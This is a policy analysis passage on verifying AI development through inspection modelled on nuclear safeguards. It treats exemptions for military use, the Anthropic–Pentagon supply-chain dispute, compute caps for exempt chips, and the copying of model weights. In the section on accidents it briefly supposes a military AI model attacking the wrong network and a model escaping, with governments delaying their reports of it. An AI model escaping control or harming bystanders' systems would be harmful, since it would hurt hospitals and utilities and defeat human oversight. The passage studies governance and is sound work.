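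On the civil side, too, an inspector could not tell from the weights whether a commercial customer was writing advertisements or planning a cyberattack. To find out, someone would have to read the customer's requests, which would expose confidential business information and details of people's private lives. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can verify a fuel rod without reading private communications.

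A model's name does not reliably show what it is used for either. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of the American government, including civilian agencies and the courts. A military exemption for every use of Claude Gov would therefore exempt much civil work.

#### The dispute so far

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it a deadline to drop those as well. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without them. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

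Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. On 27 August a California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion under a different procurement law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk.

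Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Clearinghouse case summary *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

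#### What the dispute implies for an exemption

At the February meeting Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. If the Pentagon objects to contractual limits that its supplier cannot enforce, it would probably object more strongly to foreign inspectors who could see what it was doing. An exemption for military use therefore looks like a minimum condition for American participation.

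The evidence is inconclusive. The Pentagon had worked under the two restrictions for months before it asked Anthropic to remove them, and it gave the company a security clearance in that time. If the California court is right that the government mainly wanted to punish criticism, the restrictions may have mattered less than the public quarrel.

The case also shows how civil tools contribute to military products. Government lawyers told the California court that the designation would not stop defence contractors from using Claude for other customers, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. A contractor could use Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system. That use is hard to classify as civil or military, because the contractor bought an ordinary commercial product but the result goes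 to the armed forces.

An agreement that covered only the development of large models would avoid some of these questions. Inspectors could check Claude's training in the data centres where it took place, regardless of who used the finished model. This would work less well if a defence ministry trained its own models or paid a company to train one in exempt facilities.

### A data centre with an exempt tenth

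A hypothetical data centre has 100,000 chips, each of which does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they do 4 × 10^19 a second. To find the time needed for a run of 10^26 operations, divide:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2,500,000 seconds, or about 29 days

If a tenth of a data centre's chips were exempt because they work for the armed forces, those 10,000 chips could complete a run at California's threshold in about 290 days, ten times as long as the whole data centre would need. The exemption would therefore allow one such run every year.

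| Chips on the exempt run | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 10,000 (the exempt tenth) | About 290 days |
| 14,500 (the exempt tenth and 5% of the civil chips) | About 200 days |
| 100,000 (the whole data centre) | About 29 days |

Inspectors with access to the civil chips could try to work out from the amount of civil computing whether the operator had lent any of them to the exempt run, but their estimate might be too rough. Suppose each chip could in theory do 10^15 operations a second and its useful rate is 40% of that, though the real rate varies with the program and with network delays. If inspectors could establish only that the 90,000 civil chips had averaged between 35% and 40% over a year, the uncertainty would be about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, which is more than a whole run at the threshold.

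Large reprocessing plants have the same problem, but inspectors could reduce the uncertainty in a data centre by checking individual chips, if the snapshots worked.

Euratom's experience with plants that handle both civil and military material suggests three ways to arrange such a data centre. One is to put the exempt chips in a separate building with its own network. This would be the easiest to inspect, but it would cost more and leave chips idle when the armed forces did not need them.

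The operator could instead switch the whole data centre between civil and military work, as Sellafield did with fuel after 1986. Chips have one advantage, because an operator can erase their memory, whereas plutonium stays in the pipes. But erasing it also removes evidence that inspectors might want. The changeovers would have to be rare enough for inspectors to check each one.

The remaining option is to let civil and military programs share the chips and keep separate accounts of their use. A commercial data centre would normally share chips to make the best use of its equipment, since software can reassign them in seconds, but sharing was the arrangement that worked least well at Sellafield.

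#### How to set a cap

A limit on exempt computing would have to specify both the number of chips and the total number of operations. Using a tenth of the chips all year gives the same number of operations as using every chip for 36.5 days. If the limit covered only operations per year, the armed forces could use the whole data centre and reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. With a limit of 10,000 chips at any one time, a tenth of the total, they would need about 290 days, which would give other governments longer to notice and respond.

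The limit would also have to cover the whole country. If ten such data centres each had a tenth of their chips exempt, and the operators could link them efficiently, the armed forces would again have 100,000 chips. The run would take about 29 days, even though each data centre had stayed within its limit.

### Model weights can be copied

When a state withdraws 8 kg of plutonium from civil stocks, its civil accounts fall by 8 kg, but a company that gives an army a copy of its AI model still has the model. Inspectors could therefore find every civil chip in place and every declared program in order, and still have no sign that the army had a copy.

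A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and could be copied over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. The armed forces would then need much less computing than if they had trained one from scratch. If adapting the model took 10^24 operations, 1% of the original run, the exempt tenth of the data centre could do it in under three days.

This weakens any limit that counts only exempt training, because the civil side could do the expensive work under inspection and the military side could then build on it. The exemption leaves a large gap if the aim is to slow the growth of military AI, but inspectors may still learn a good deal about what the most capable models can do, because they could examine the model before the armed forces adapted it.

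An agreement could require notice before a company transferred model weights to the armed forces, as Britain gives notice before it withdraws nuclear material from safeguards. Honest governments would then have a lawful way to put civil models to military use. But copying weights leaves the originals in place, so inspectors could not detect an unreported transfer by looking for something missing, and the notice would depend much more on trust than it does for plutonium. Britain could bring borrowed uranium back under safeguards, but inspectors could not verify that a model had returned to civil use, because the army could keep a copy.

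Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an army can use one without telling the developer. A rule about notice would therefore have no practical effect. Inspectors could check the training run before the weights are published, but the distinction between civil and military models would matter little afterwards.

### Objections to leaving the military out

Critics can argue that the worst risks come from the exempt military uses. An army may give a model more authority over weapons or networks than a company would, and it may test the model in secret.

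Supporters can reply that seeing part of AI development is better than seeing none, and this argument is stronger for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. France and Britain made their weapons plutonium in reactors and plants that they kept outside inspection, whereas the Pentagon obtained Claude from a company that had built its main product for commercial customers. As long as armed forces adapt civil models, inspectors at the companies can examine much of what the armed forces later receive.

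Partial inspection can do harm if governments treat it as complete. A clean report on civil data centres might reassure the public while a more capable model was being trained at an exempt military site. Euratom and the IAEA reduce this danger by confining their conclusions to declared or selected material, and an AI inspectorate would need to limit its conclusions just as carefully.

Companies and governments might also relabel civil work as military, which would be as hard to disprove as it is under Euratom. AI developers might find relabelling more attractive, because a model trained in an exempt building could later be sold to the public. Requiring inspection before any exempt model entered civil use would remove most of the commercial benefit.

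Governments could also declare how many exempt chips they had and accept a cap. But armed forces might keep their chip numbers secret, as Britain did with its military plutonium until 1998, by which time it had no production left to conceal. The United States and China are still building up their computing power, so both have more reason for secrecy than Britain had then.

Accidents create a different problem because the harm can spread beyond the exempt site. If a military model attacked the wrong computer network, it could harm hospitals and power companies whether or not it was exempt. People living near the submarine Tireless at Gibraltar faced a similar risk.

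Warnings could cover military accidents even if inspections did not. Wu writes that the alert system China and the United States agreed on in September 2026 concerns "AI-related incidents", and mentions no restriction to civil systems. A government can report that a model has escaped without explaining what it was for. But it might delay the report to protect a secret operation, and a delay of hours could matter more for an escaped model than for a damaged reactor in port.

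Supporters of a limited agreement also hope that trust will grow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Its safeguards are now extensive, and the agency has 178 member states. An AI inspectorate could likewise begin with a few data centres and take on more as its methods improved.

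There may not be much time to set up civil AI oversight. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) records the criticism that AI develops faster than institutions can respond. It also describes the possibility that several overlapping bodies will govern AI instead of one agency. The United States and China already deal with chip exports, incident warnings and military decisions through separate measures, and could add inspection to one of them without waiting for a comprehensive treaty.

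Nuclear inspection is also a weaker precedent for trust growing over time than it looks. Inspection expanded most in states that had promised not to build nuclear weapons. Britain opened its military reprocessing to inspectors only after it had stopped making plutonium for weapons. The United States and China have not reached a comparable point with AI, because their armed forces are still acquiring new systems.
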